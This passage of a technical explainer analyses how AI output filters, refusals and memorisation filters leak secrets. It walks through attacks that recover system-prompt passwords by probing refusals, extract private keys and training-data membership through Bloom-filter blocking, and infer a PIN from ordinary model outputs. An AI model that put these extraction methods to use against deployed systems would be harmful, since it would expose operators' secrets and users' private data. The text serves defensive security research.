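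Small differences between reactions lower this minimum. One contest defence, by the team CyberSentinels, used a Python function with three outcomes. If the reply did not contain the secret, the function left it alone. If the reply contained the secret, the function returned an apology, and if the user's message contained it too, the apology began by naming what the user had typed. Three outcomes can reveal up to 1.58 bits per query, which lowers the minimum from 36 answers to 23. The two versions of the apology also distinguish a correct guess by the user from a disclosure by the model.

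The team instructed its second filter, a language model, to replace both apologies with the same fixed message, and it did so in the one chat that Debenedetti and colleagues print. That would leave the user with two possible outcomes. A line of ordinary code could have made the replacement more dependably.

A character-altering filter decides whether to mask each character, and the user sees all those decisions at once as a pattern of asterisks. Millions of patterns are possible, so a single query can leak more than the one bit that a yes-or-no filter can leak.

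Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the same reasoning to language models in general. For a hidden string with K equally likely values, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least this many queries:

```
N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1) / (bits leaked per query)
```

For a six-character password and a 10% failure rate, the formula gives a minimum of 32 queries if each query leaks one bit, and 70 if each leaks 0.45 bits. Making that many queries does not guarantee success.

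The paper's better-known formula, log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits leaked per query, is simpler but should not be used for filters. For a 1% failure rate at one bit per query, it gives about seven queries. An attacker who wants one yes-or-no fact about the secret, with both answers equally likely, needs only one query if the filter always answers correctly. For a whole password, seven queries are too few, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 128 candidates.

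Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support the broader idea that attackers need fewer queries when more information leaks. They attacked seven models, trying to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers and recover text that the models had been made to forget. When the attacks adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries. An attacker needed about a thousand queries when seeing only the answers, but a few dozen when also seeing the model's full reasoning. These figures don't apply to output filters, because the experiments measured leaks from the models themselves.

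### Minimum lengths in build logs

Software teams have long used a simpler version of these filters in build logs. A build service runs the automated jobs that compile, test and release a team's software, and logs what each job prints. The jobs use passwords and keys, so the service masks these values in the log, but many services do not mask short ones.

The minimum length a value must have to be masked varies widely. CircleCI masks only values of more than four characters and exempts "true" and "false", according to its article *why are words being masked with asterisks in the build log*. Buildkite requires at least six characters under its default rules, and GitLab requires eight. In July 2026, Vercel, a web hosting company, set its minimum at 32, according to Healey (2026) in *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*.

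The companies say they set these limits mainly to keep logs readable. The code documentation for Buildkite's filter on pkg.go.dev gives the example of a secret set to the word "none", which the filter would remove from useful output if there were no minimum length. Spacelift's *Why is part of my logs being unexpectedly redacted or masked?* describes customers who accidentally saved a single space as a secret. The service then masked text wherever a space occurred.

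The same limit reduces leakage, because a short string turns up often in ordinary text and each masked occurrence helps identify it. If every space in a log is masked, a reader can tell that the secret is a space. A user's post on Buildkite's forum, *Best practices for handling redacted vars in Buildkite pipelines*, reports errors when a job tried to store the value "1", and suggests that the value matched part of a longer token. If that diagnosis is right, anyone who saw the error could infer that the token contained a 1.

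A minimum length is only a rough safeguard, since length does not guarantee randomness. There are 218 trillion strings of eight letters and digits but only tens of thousands of eight-letter English words, and an attacker could run a list of those words through a chatbot's filter in a few dozen long replies. GitLab's original proposal, *Simple masking of protected variables in logs*, suggested a minimum "like 8 characters" and also proposed excluding values that were just a word. Users may not learn the reason for the minimum. GitLab's *Explain why masked CI variable value length must be at least 8* notes that the error message for a short value gave the minimum without mentioning masking.

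These services also have an easier problem than a chatbot does. GitLab's proposal offered protection only against unintentional output, and CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* describes masking as a "best-effort defense against accidental disclosure" that malicious authors can easily bypass. A chatbot's users may be hostile from the first message and can send thousands more, so a threshold that suits a build log is only a minimum for a chatbot.

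A chatbot developer who adopts such a threshold should apply it to the shortest string that triggers the filter, because the length of the secret can be misleading. The contest's six-character secrets would have met Buildkite's minimum but not GitLab's, while the five characters that triggered Hestia's filter would have met neither. A filter that alters characters reacts to a single character, even if the secret is a random 32-character key.

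## Refusals and withheld items as yes-or-no answers about a secret

A filter that masks single characters shows the user where it acted. Many developers instead withhold the whole reply and show a fixed message or nothing. The user then can't see which part of the reply set off the filter, so a blocked reply reveals much less than a masked alphabet. But if the filter always treats the same text the same way, the user still gets one yes-or-no answer to a question of their choice.

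Suppose the password is again b7Kq2x and the filter blocks any reply that contains three consecutive characters from it. A user asks the chatbot to repeat "7Kr" and gets "7Kr" back. The user then asks it to repeat "7Kq" and gets "I can't help with that." Neither string means anything to an outsider, so the most likely reason for the refusal is that "7Kq" is part of the password.

Asking for repetition works, like asking for the alphabet, because the user knows what the model wrote before the filter acted. It is also more flexible, because the user can choose any guess for the chatbot to repeat, such as a string, a name or a sentence about the application's instructions. The user learns about the secret only because the chatbot refuses to repeat some guesses.

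### A hidden word limit

Jiang, Jin and He (2024) explain in *PromptKeeper* why refusing is a natural mistake when protecting a secret. Services commonly refuse when a reply would contain harmful material, which works because the aim is to keep the material from the user. To protect a secret, a service must also prevent the user from telling whether the original reply would have leaked it. The paper calls the withheld reply a denial of service and shows how an attacker can use it as a side channel.

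The demonstration used an email-writing assistant whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. A detector checked replies for statistical traces of the system prompt instead of particular strings. It compared the probability the model assigned to its own reply with typical values for replies written with and without the system prompt. When the detector found a leak, the application returned nothing, so asking directly about the word limit would probably have failed.

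The researchers instead told the assistant to repeat a sentence stating a word limit for its replies, and tried limits from 20 to 200 words. The assistant repeated the sentence when the limit was far from 100 and returned nothing when it was close. This happened however strict they made the detector. When they replaced the empty replies with new ones generated from a dummy system prompt, the assistant repeated the sentence every time.

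As with passwords, the detector helps the attacker by also reacting to near misses. This shortens the search, although one blocked guess does not give the exact limit. Suppose the detector reacts to anything from 90 to 110. Guesses of 20, 40, 60 and so on will hit that range within ten messages, and about ten more will find its two ends. The limit is then probably a round number near the middle. If the filter reacted only to "100", the search could take 180 guesses.

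Jiang and colleagues also mention an earlier defence that refuses whenever the reply shares a run of words with the system prompt. They criticise it for missing paraphrases, but it also has the same side channel. An attacker who finds one shared run can drop its first word and try different words at the end until the filter refuses again, recovering the system prompt one word at a time.

The word-limit demonstration covers only one prompt and one number, but the weakness is probably common because many business rules have few possible values. For example, a sales assistant might have an instruction never to offer a discount above 15%. An attacker would need to test only a few dozen percentages to find the limit.

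In the ChatGPT case of 2024, the secret was a list of names that made the chatbot cut off conversations. For 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter tested other names and found that those of two law professors caused the same error. The filter reacted consistently, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, so one attempt per name was enough. Users could also track changes to the list by retesting names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that one name had started working while several others still failed.

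### Checking candidates without using up guesses

A refusal is especially useful to an attacker who already has a candidate secret. Debenedetti and colleagues found that some contest defences changed their response only when the reply contained the exact secret. A team that had extracted several strings could therefore have the model repeat each one to see which was real. Decoys did not protect against this check if the filter ignored them.

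Each team had ten official guesses per defence and scored nothing for that defence if all ten were wrong. The limit applied only to guesses submitted to the contest's judging system, so a team could use the filter to confirm guesses without using up any of the ten.

An attacker can also use a blocking filter to find the right candidate in a long list. Suppose the filter blocks any reply containing the exact password, and the attacker knows the password's six different characters but not their order. That leaves 720 candidates. The attacker asks the model to repeat 360 of them. If the application blocks the reply, the password is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. By halving the remaining list each time, the attacker can identify the password in at most ten replies. In the contest, an attacker who opened a new chat for each of ten replies would have lost 500 of the 1,050 points.

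Real applications can also fail to count such checks. A login page may lock an account after ten wrong passwords, but an attacker can test guesses in the chatbot and enter only the correct password on the login page. The account never locks, and the login records show one successful attempt. A limit on guesses therefore has to cover every component that reacts to them.

### When the model does the refusing

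This leak can also happen without a separate filter, because a model with the secret in its system prompt can react to it too. Serpa and colleagues noticed this in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-pro. They used the same system prompt as in the rest of their study, with the code HpwxuMA9wI3oSeqP.

The researchers asked the model to repeat a list of random three-character strings exactly. Some lists included "Hpw", the first three characters of the code, and others included the lowercase "hpw". They then ran the same test on DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Google's Gemini-3.8-flash, with 20 probes per condition. The table shows how often each model refused.

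| Model | Random strings only | With "Hpw" | With "hpw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo's refusals sometimes included a reason that confirmed the guess outright. In two replies printed in the paper, MiMo repeated 25 of the 26 strings and left out the last. In one of them, it added that the missing item "happens to overlap with information I've been asked to keep confidential". Leaving out one item reveals more than refusing the whole list, because it shows which string matched.

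In another reply, MiMo repeated the full list, including "hpw", but added that it would not comment on any entries that were guesses at the code. If such notes appear only when the list contains a fragment, they also leak information. The table would not show this, since it records only whether the model complied or refused. DeepSeek gave no reasons for its refusals.

The instructions not to reveal the code and not to confirm guesses are hard to follow together. A model that withholds part of the code to avoid revealing it confirms the user's guess. Repeating the list, as Gemini did every time, reveals less because the user wrote it.

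A model can resist direct extraction and still leak in this way. Neither MiMo-v2.6-pro nor Gemini-3.8-flash is on the study's list of models that disclosed the code, yet MiMo reacted to a fragment of it and Gemini did not. A developer who compared them only on the disclosure results would miss this difference.

### How strong the evidence is

Twenty probes per condition is a small sample, and the researchers report no statistical tests. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows how easily chance could have produced each difference. MiMo refused eight times in the 40 probes with random strings only or with "Hpw" added, and all eight refusals came when "Hpw" was present. If the fragment made no difference, the probability that all eight would fall in the same group of 20 is:

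```
p = 2 × C(20, 8) / C(40, 8) = 0.003
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the factor of 2 is included because the refusals could have fallen in either group. For DeepSeek's ten refusals, p is 0.0004. Both results are strong evidence of a real difference, even after correcting for the comparison of two versions of the fragment in three models.

The lowercase results are less clear. MiMo's three refusals against none give p = 0.23, so they could easily be due to chance. Serpa and colleagues describe MiMo's behaviour as case-sensitive, but the difference between eight refusals and three is also weak evidence (p = 0.16). DeepSeek's results support case sensitivity much better, with ten refusals against none. Case sensitivity matters to an attacker because it reveals the secret's capitals as well as its letters.

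The test does not show that the secret caused the refusals, because "Hpw" might look suspicious for another reason, such as containing "pw", a common abbreviation for "password". MiMo's explanations make this unlikely in its case. DeepSeek gave no explanations, but it repeated "hpw", which also contains "pw", all 20 times. A better control would keep "Hpw" in the list and put a different code in the system prompt. If the refusals stopped, the original code must have caused them.

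An attacker who relies on a model's refusals faces the same uncertainty. If MiMo refuses a list with a true fragment 40% of the time, one normal reply is only weak evidence that a list has none. If attempts are independent, a list with a true fragment would get nine normal replies in a row only about 1% of the time (0.6⁹). At DeepSeek's 50% refusal rate, seven attempts are enough to reach that level. If a list is equally likely to contain a fragment or not, and the model never refuses a harmless list, one probe of MiMo provides about 0.24 bits on average. A filter that always reacted to a true fragment would provide one bit.

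However, the model may sometimes refuse harmless lists. Zero refusals in 20 attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, about three quarters of harmless lists would get at least one refusal in nine attempts. The attacker would then have to compare how often the model refused each list, which takes more messages. A few hundred more control probes would give a much better estimate of the false alarm rate.

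### From one fragment to the whole code

Serpa and colleagues tested one fragment of a code they already knew. They did not recover a full secret this way, and they left a thorough study of the leak to future work.

By a rough estimate, an attacker might need about 5,700 messages to find one three-character fragment of the code. This assumes that every fragment produces refusals as often as "Hpw" does with MiMo, and that false alarms are negligible. Of the 238,328 possible three-character strings, 14 occur in the code, so an attacker testing them in random order would find the first after about 15,900 strings on average. That is roughly 640 lists of 25, with nine attempts per list.

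The remaining characters take far fewer messages to find. After "Hpw", for example, the next fragment must begin with "pw", which leaves only 62 possibilities. Extending the fragment to the full code would take roughly another thousand messages. The total is not far above the 5,000 messages that Deep and colleagues' automated attacker sent in a full-length campaign, so the number of messages alone would not rule out the attack.

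The estimate depends most on whether other fragments behave like "Hpw", which the experiment did not test. A model may react more readily to the first characters of a code than to three characters from the middle. If so, an attacker would need many more repetitions, or might recover only the beginning of the code.

### Masked fields that users can still search

Databases can leak in a similar way when they hide a value on the screen but still use it in searches. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* gives an example in which a user sees every employee's salary as 0. The user asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001, and the database returns two names, each with the salary shown as 0. The mask worked as designed, but the user now knows both people earn about 100,000.

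A user could find one person's salary by first asking whether it is above 500,000, then halving the range with each search. Twenty searches are enough to find any whole-number salary up to about a million. In *Dynamic Data Masking*, a post on Microsoft's database blog, Tripathy (2026) confirms that these searches compare the real values and calls this expected behaviour. In its documentation, Microsoft recommends masking to prevent accidental exposure, but warns that it does not stop users who can write their own queries from inferring the data.

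Developers could easily overlook this warning when they connect a database to an AI agent. Microsoft (2026) lists as a benefit that applications cannot bypass masking, and calls it especially valuable when an AI agent has access to the database. Masking does limit what the agent sees in its results, but an agent that can write its own search conditions is in the same position as the user in the salary example.

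An application that hides records can still leak their contents if it shows how many match a search. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that they could infer protected data in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to manage internal services, by combining search filters with the record count on list pages. According to *CVE-2025-3648* in NVD, a US government database of vulnerabilities, certain access settings could expose data this way even to users who had not logged in. Varonis reported the flaw in February 2024, and ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025.

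A developer might try to fix this by refusing any search that matches too few records. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 why this is not enough. Their example is a database of 12 university employees that refuses to answer questions about fewer than two people or more than ten. The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. A direct question matches one person, so the database refuses it. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all five women, then for the total of the four women who are not computer science professors:

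```
Dodd's salary = 90,000 − 75,000 = 15,000
```

The database allows both questions because each matches enough people. Denning and colleagues call the second group a tracker because it helps the questioner track down information about one person. They show that a questioner can often use a single well-chosen group to work out the answer to every forbidden question in a database, without already knowing anything about the people in it. Such a group can exist even when the minimum is as high as a quarter of all records, so raising the minimum makes the database less useful long before it protects the records.

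Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe an AI agent that searched a masked email field and reported two matching records for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". Their automatic check recorded no failure because it looked only for the protected values, not for what the counts revealed about them.

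## Filters that block memorised text and reveal the training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them word for word, which may expose personal details or copyrighted work. A developer can respond by checking replies against the training data and blocking any match. The filter then holds up to billions of pieces of text, and users can learn which ones from what it blocks.

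Membership inference is the task of working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the text. For example, if a model was trained on a clinic's letters to its patients, confirming that a letter was in the training data reveals that its recipient was a patient.

### Memorisation-free decoding

The simplest filter checks the finished reply and rejects it if it matches text in the training data. This works badly when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, because it may write the same passage at every attempt and the user never gets an answer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) proposed memorisation-free decoding, which replaces single tokens while the model is writing.

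A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Before the system emits a token, it joins the token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting sequence of ten. If the training data contains that sequence, the system moves on to the next most likely token:

```
next_token(text so far):
    for each possible token t, from most to least likely:
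        if (last 9 tokens of the text so far + t) is not in the filter:
            return t
```

Blocking memorised text resembles substituting characters in a password, and the result can be just as visible. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of such a filter turning "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" into "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season".

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text before every token would be too slow, so the system uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. To store a sequence, the system uses several hash functions to convert it into positions in the row, and writes a one at each position. To look up a sequence, the system computes its positions again. If any position holds a zero, the sequence is definitely not in the set. If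 they all hold ones, it probably is, but other sequences may have put those ones there.

Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, which requires about 9.6 bits per stored sequence. They built their filter from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and stored only the sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter was 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

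The largest version of GPT-Neo, an openly available model trained on the Pile, reproduced more than 12,000 test passages exactly without the filter and only four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the filter did not include them.

The paper's main finding, however, was that near copies still got through. Models produced them without being prompted to evade the filter, for example by misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". GitHub Copilot's filter stopped it from completing a well-known routine from the video game Quake, but let the routine through after a small change to the prompt's formatting. In these cases the text evaded the filter, whereas the side channel arises when the filter successfully blocks text.

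### What an unblocked reply proves

If a filter blocks every stored sequence, users can infer that any text it passes is not in its collection, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 study of side channels. If the filter covers all the training data, a user who gets the system to write a long enough passage knows for certain that the passage was not in that data. The Bloom filter sometimes blocks new text by mistake, but this does not weaken the conclusion because it never passes stored text.

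Proving that a text was in the training data is harder. If the expected words don't appear in the output, the filter may have blocked them, or the model may have generated different ones. The study describes two methods, each for a different situation.

In the easier case, users can switch the filter off. With the filter off, the attacker asks the model to continue the text from various starting points until it produces a correct continuation. The attacker then switches the filter on and resends the prompt that worked. If the model always answers the same prompt in the same way and the continuation changes, the filter must have blocked it. If the model never produces a correct continuation, the test is inconclusive.

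When the filter is permanent, the attacker makes the expected words so likely that only the filter could plausibly prevent them. The attacker repeats the text several times in the prompt, stopping the last copy just before the end. Language models readily continue a repeated pattern, so if the model doesn't finish the last copy, the filter has probably intervened.

Suppose the sentence "The door code at the lake house is 4071" occurs once in the training data. To keep the example short, the filter stores five-word sequences and treats each word or number as one token. A user who knows everything except the code writes a prompt that repeats the sentence with a guessed code, but leaves the code off the last copy. The model completes that copy with the guess if it is wrong, such as 1234, but if the guess is 4071, the filter blocks "the lake house is 4071" and the model outputs something else.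 Finding a four-digit code this way takes at most 10,000 guesses.

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter would also block about 100 wrong codes. Repeating the test would not help, because a Bloom filter gives the same result for the same text every time. But if the user knows which word follows the code in the training data, they can test each remaining candidate followed by that word. About one wrong code would remain, and a second known word would usually eliminate it.

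The method works because the filter checks each new token together with the tokens before it, even if those came from the user. The attacker can supply most of a sequence and have the model write only the last token, so that each query tests that token.

### Dating Copilot's data

In June 2022, Copilot gained a setting that blocked suggestions matching 150 or more characters of public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to estimate when collection of Copilot's training data ended.

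The researchers chose tqdm, a popular Python library for displaying progress bars, because its developers make frequent, dated changes. They sampled changes whose code was still in the latest version and ran their test on each. With the filter on, Copilot could write the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, but from a noticeably smaller share of the earlier ones. They concluded that the training data ended in October 2021, which was also the cutoff for other models from OpenAI, the company that built Copilot's model.

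Some code from before October 2021 also got through the filter, so a single test would have been unreliable. The date comes from the change in the overall pattern.

It is unclear whether the date applies to the model's training data, because the test reveals what the filter holds, and the two collections may differ. In a description from the time, which Ippolito and colleagues reproduce, GitHub mentioned matching against "public code on GitHub", not against training data. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, also sells a code-matching filter to other developers, and GitHub announced code referencing for Copilot and for Microsoft's Azure AI together. In a 2024 version of its *Quickstart* for the Azure filter, Microsoft warned that the filter's index ended on November 6, 2021, within weeks of the date the researchers had inferred.

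If Copilot used the same index, the experiment may have dated the index, and the training data may have ended at about the same time for a related reason. An outsider could not tell from this test whether it had dated the index or the training data. Customers no longer need to infer the date for the Azure filter because Microsoft tells them. By 2026, that date had moved to April 6, 2023.

### Extracting private keys

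The date reveals little about any individual, but the same test can recover text the attacker has never seen. An attacker who knows how a passage begins can test every possible next token, keep the one the filter blocks, and repeat.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on OpenSSH private keys, which people use to log in to remote computers. These keys suit the attack because they all begin with the same header line. The researchers built a Bloom filter from every 20-token sequence in GPT-Neo's training data and added 1,000 keys to it. Each key was 512 bytes long in base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This was a simulation, since the keys were only in the filter and the models had never trained on them. The paper's introduction, however, describes the keys as coming from a model's training set.

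The test judged single tokens with more than 99.9% accuracy. High accuracy is easy to reach here, because a test that rejected every one of 10,000 candidates would be wrong only about the correct one and score 99.99%. The test was also not enough by itself, because with more than 10,000 possible tokens at each step, an error rate of 0.1% could leave about ten wrong candidates alongside the right one. The researchers therefore tried the tokens most common in base64 text first, and backtracked whenever no next token fitted.

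The extraction rate is better evidence that the attack works:

| GPT-Neo model | Keys extracted | Mean queries per key |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

At one query per second, recovering a key would take about four days. The attack would need roughly two and a half times as many queries as there were chats in the whole 2024 contest. That is still tiny compared with the number of possible keys, for the same reason as with a filter that reacts to the beginning of a password.

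### Why the model need not have memorised anything

Model size made almost no difference to the extraction rate. Ippolito and colleagues found that larger models memorise considerably more, so an attack that depended on memorisation should have worked better on them. This attack only requires the model to copy text from the prompt, which even the smallest model could do. The information comes from the filter, as it did when a developer removed a password from the system prompt but left it in the filter.

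An attacker can exploit a Bloom filter without reading it, because the application looks up whatever the attacker asks the model to write. The filter's lack of readable text therefore doesn't protect the training data, although a developer might reasonably think it makes the filter as safe to expose as a table of scrambled passwords.

Training the model privately doesn't stop this leak either. Differential privacy, the strongest standard protection, adds noise during training so that no single example can change the model much. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the model. The filter's reaction to a passage can still depend entirely on one training example, so adding a filter to a privately trained model removes the guarantee for the system as a whole.

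*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the converse point that limiting what outsiders can infer about the training data does not stop a model from producing a memorised string. A developer may therefore want both protections, but using a filter to block memorised strings makes the training data easier to infer.

Membership inference without a filter is usually much harder. *Winter Soldier* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that such attacks perform close to chance on large language models, and notes that they need access to the model's weights or output probabilities. An attacker who exploits a filter needs only prompts and replies. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports much better results without a filter, with an average AUC of 0.908. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random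 text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method looks for the change that fine-tuning (additional training) makes to a model, and needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. It had not been tested on the much larger body of text used in a model's original training.

### What limits the attack

The experiment that extracted a private key was close to a best case for the attacker. To test a token against a filter of 20-token sequences, the attacker has to know the 19 tokens before it. A private key's standard header provides them, and a form letter might provide them for a patient's name, but most private text has no such predictable beginning. The attack also needs hundreds of thousands of nearly identical prompts, which an operator could notice or limit.

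The simulated filter matched sequences exactly, so the attacker could tell the right token from thousands of wrong ones. Copilot's filter also blocked near matches. If it blocks both the correct passage and a version with one wrong token, the attacker can't tell which token is right. Approximate matching matters much less for finding a date, because the attacker already has the code and only wants to know whether the filter blocks it.

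The attack depends most on what the developer puts in the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues stored every sequence, including those that occurred only once. Ippolito and colleagues' filter left out anything that occurred fewer than ten times, so the attack would not have found a key that appeared once in the training data. A model is also least likely to repeat text that appears only once. Leaving out such text therefore gives up some protection against copying, as the four passages that got through show, but it keeps the rare private strings that an attacker would most want out of the filter.

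### How deployed filters work in 2026

Copilot now checks each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says it refreshes the index every few months and finds matches in fewer than 1% of suggestions. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.

Individual subscribers can still turn the filter that blocks matching suggestions on or off. GitHub says that the blocking option hides matches and near matches "in most GitHub Copilot products". One exception is Copilot's autonomous coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent does not block matching code even if the user has chosen to block it, and instead highlights it in the session log with a link to the original.

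When users allow matches, Copilot lists the address of each matching file, its licence if it found one, and in some cases a snippet of the matching code, as sample log entries from GitHub show. Someone can therefore find out without an attack whether the index contains a piece of public code, by having Copilot suggest the code and reading the log.

This openness does little harm because the index contains code that was public when GitHub collected it. The main exception is deleted code, which GitHub warns the search may still match, so the index could confirm for months that a file once existed. A developer who accidentally publishes a key should replace it rather than rely on deleting it.

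An unblocked suggestion is also weaker evidence about the training data than it seemed in 2023. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has been allowed to train models on interactions from users on its individual plans unless they opt out. Their private code is not in the public index, so the filter cannot confirm that a model trained on it. A suggestion that passes the filter may therefore still match training data.

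Google's Gemini models have a similar filter that labels the responses it blocks. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini returned only the label "RECITATION" and a link. A log posted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* shows the same label in June 2026. The label helps honest developers find out why a request failed. It also makes a permanent filter easier to probe, because attackers no longer have to work out whether the filter intervened or the model produced other words.

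### Later defences

No published work seems to have repeated the 2023 attack on a deployed filter, and research on memorisation filters still mostly measures how well they prevent copying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) proposes another way to reduce copying and compares it with other methods, including memorisation-free decoding that blocks sequences of 3 to 10 tokens. Blocking shorter sequences prevents more copying but also makes the attack easier, because with a three-token filter an attacker needs to know only two tokens to test the next.

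Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, developed a filter that rewrites copied passages. It finds them with a Bloom filter and has a language model reword them, repeating the process until no copied passage exceeds a chosen length. The result is more natural than text in which single tokens have been replaced. If rewording fails, the system can decline to answer, and with this option it guarantees that no copied passage above that length reaches the user.

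An attacker can use that guarantee to test whether a text is in the protected collection. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, one of the values tested in the paper, and a user asks the system to repeat an 80-character sentence exactly. If the sentence comes back unchanged, it is not in the collection, but if the system rewords it or declines, it probably is. This may matter little for published books and news articles, but rewriting would not necessarily make the same design safe for private records.

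The closest later parallel comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a gate that recognises questions about those examples and changes the model's internal activity while it answers. Without the gate, five membership inference attacks identified the examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1. The gate lowered the AUC to about 0.25 for four of the attacks and to 0.71 for the fifth.

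An AUC of 0.25 is as informative to an attacker as 0.75, although it looks like excellent protection. The gate had made the forgotten examples look less familiar than text the model had not been trained on, so an attacker who knew about the gate could reverse the attack's usual rule and pick out the examples that looked unusually unfamiliar. To hide them from these four attacks, the gate would have had to make them look as familiar as new text, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5.

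## What unfiltered wording, length and timing still reveal

Even a reply that an output filter leaves unchanged can depend on a secret. Suppose the filter catches every copy and near copy of a password, and the attacker sees only the replies it didn't change. If the password is in the system prompt, it may still have affected the model's wording and the reply's length. The filter's checks may also have affected how quickly the reply arrived.

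### How a secret affects unrelated text

A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token from the system prompt and the conversation so far. Changing a PIN in the system prompt therefore changes these probabilities slightly, even if the user has asked about something else. For example, a model asked for a random number might start with "8" 14% of the time with one PIN in its prompt and 10% of the time with another. A single "8" is very weak evidence of which PIN is there, but a reply contains many tokens, and each can add a little more evidence.

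Researchers have found a related effect in training, known as subliminal learning. A model that prefers owls writes lists of random numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquires the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that the lists must differ somehow from those of an ordinary model, or training on them would have no effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines one proposed explanation, token entanglement, in which the probabilities of certain animal and number tokens rise and fall together. Such links need not make sense to a person, so a filter that searches for owl-related words would find nothing in the lists.

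### Reading a PIN from lists of numbers

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya, Kruegel and Vigna tested whether an attacker could recover a secret from these small shifts. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and told the model not to reveal it. They asked the model for ten different random even integers between 0 and 9,999.

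To imitate a strict filter, the researchers discarded any list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from the PIN in one digit. For the PIN 2580, this rules out 60 numbers, including 8052 and 2570.

The attacker in this experiment has the model's weights and knows the whole system prompt except the PIN. Under the principle of open design, developers should prepare for such an attacker. For each candidate PIN, the attacker fills in the system prompt and uses a copy of the model to calculate how probable the observed list would have been, without generating any new text.

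```
score of one output = (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pT) / T
total for a candidate = sum of its scores over all outputs
```

Here p1 is the probability of the first token of the output if the candidate is the real PIN, p2 is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on for all T tokens. Dividing by T gives every list the same weight, however many tokens it has. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest total.

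Suppose the real PIN is 2580 and the attacker is comparing it with 7391. To keep the example short, the first output is the single number 4826, each digit is one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability if the PIN is 2580 | Probability if the PIN is 7391 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Average of the natural logarithms | −2.00 | −2.07 |

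The output is about a third more likely if the PIN is 2580, which is weak evidence. Suppose two more outputs score −2.06 and −2.01 for 2580, and −2.04 and −2.07 for 7391. The first of these favours the wrong PIN, but the totals across all three outputs are −6.07 for 2580 and −6.18 for 7391, so the attacker correctly chooses 2580.

### How much the lists revealed

A single list was often enough to identify which of five prompts had produced it. Four of the prompts contained different PINs, and the fifth was a control with no password. The researchers generated 50 lists under each. The scoring identified the right prompt for 193 of the 250 lists (77.2%), compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after they discarded the near copies. Direct copying could not have explained much of the result, since only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN. Three of the four PINs were odd,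 so a correct list of even numbers could not include them.

Finding an unknown PIN among all 10,000 possibilities takes more lists. The researchers developed their method on 12 PINs, identifying none from a single list and half from 20 lists. Without changing the method further, they then tried it on 50 new PINs, with about 20 filtered lists for each. The top candidate was correct for 24 of the 50 (48%), compared with 0.01% for a random guess. The correct PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 and among the top ten for 42. A login page that locks after ten wrong attempts would therefore have failed to protect 42 of the 50 PINs. The min-entropy leakage was about 12.2 of a PIN's 13.3 bits.

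These figures may understate the leak, because the researchers didn't score every candidate on every list. That would have taken 200,000 runs of the model per PIN, so they used a search to pick about 250 to 320 candidates and scored only those in full. For four of the 50 PINs, the search missed the correct answer.

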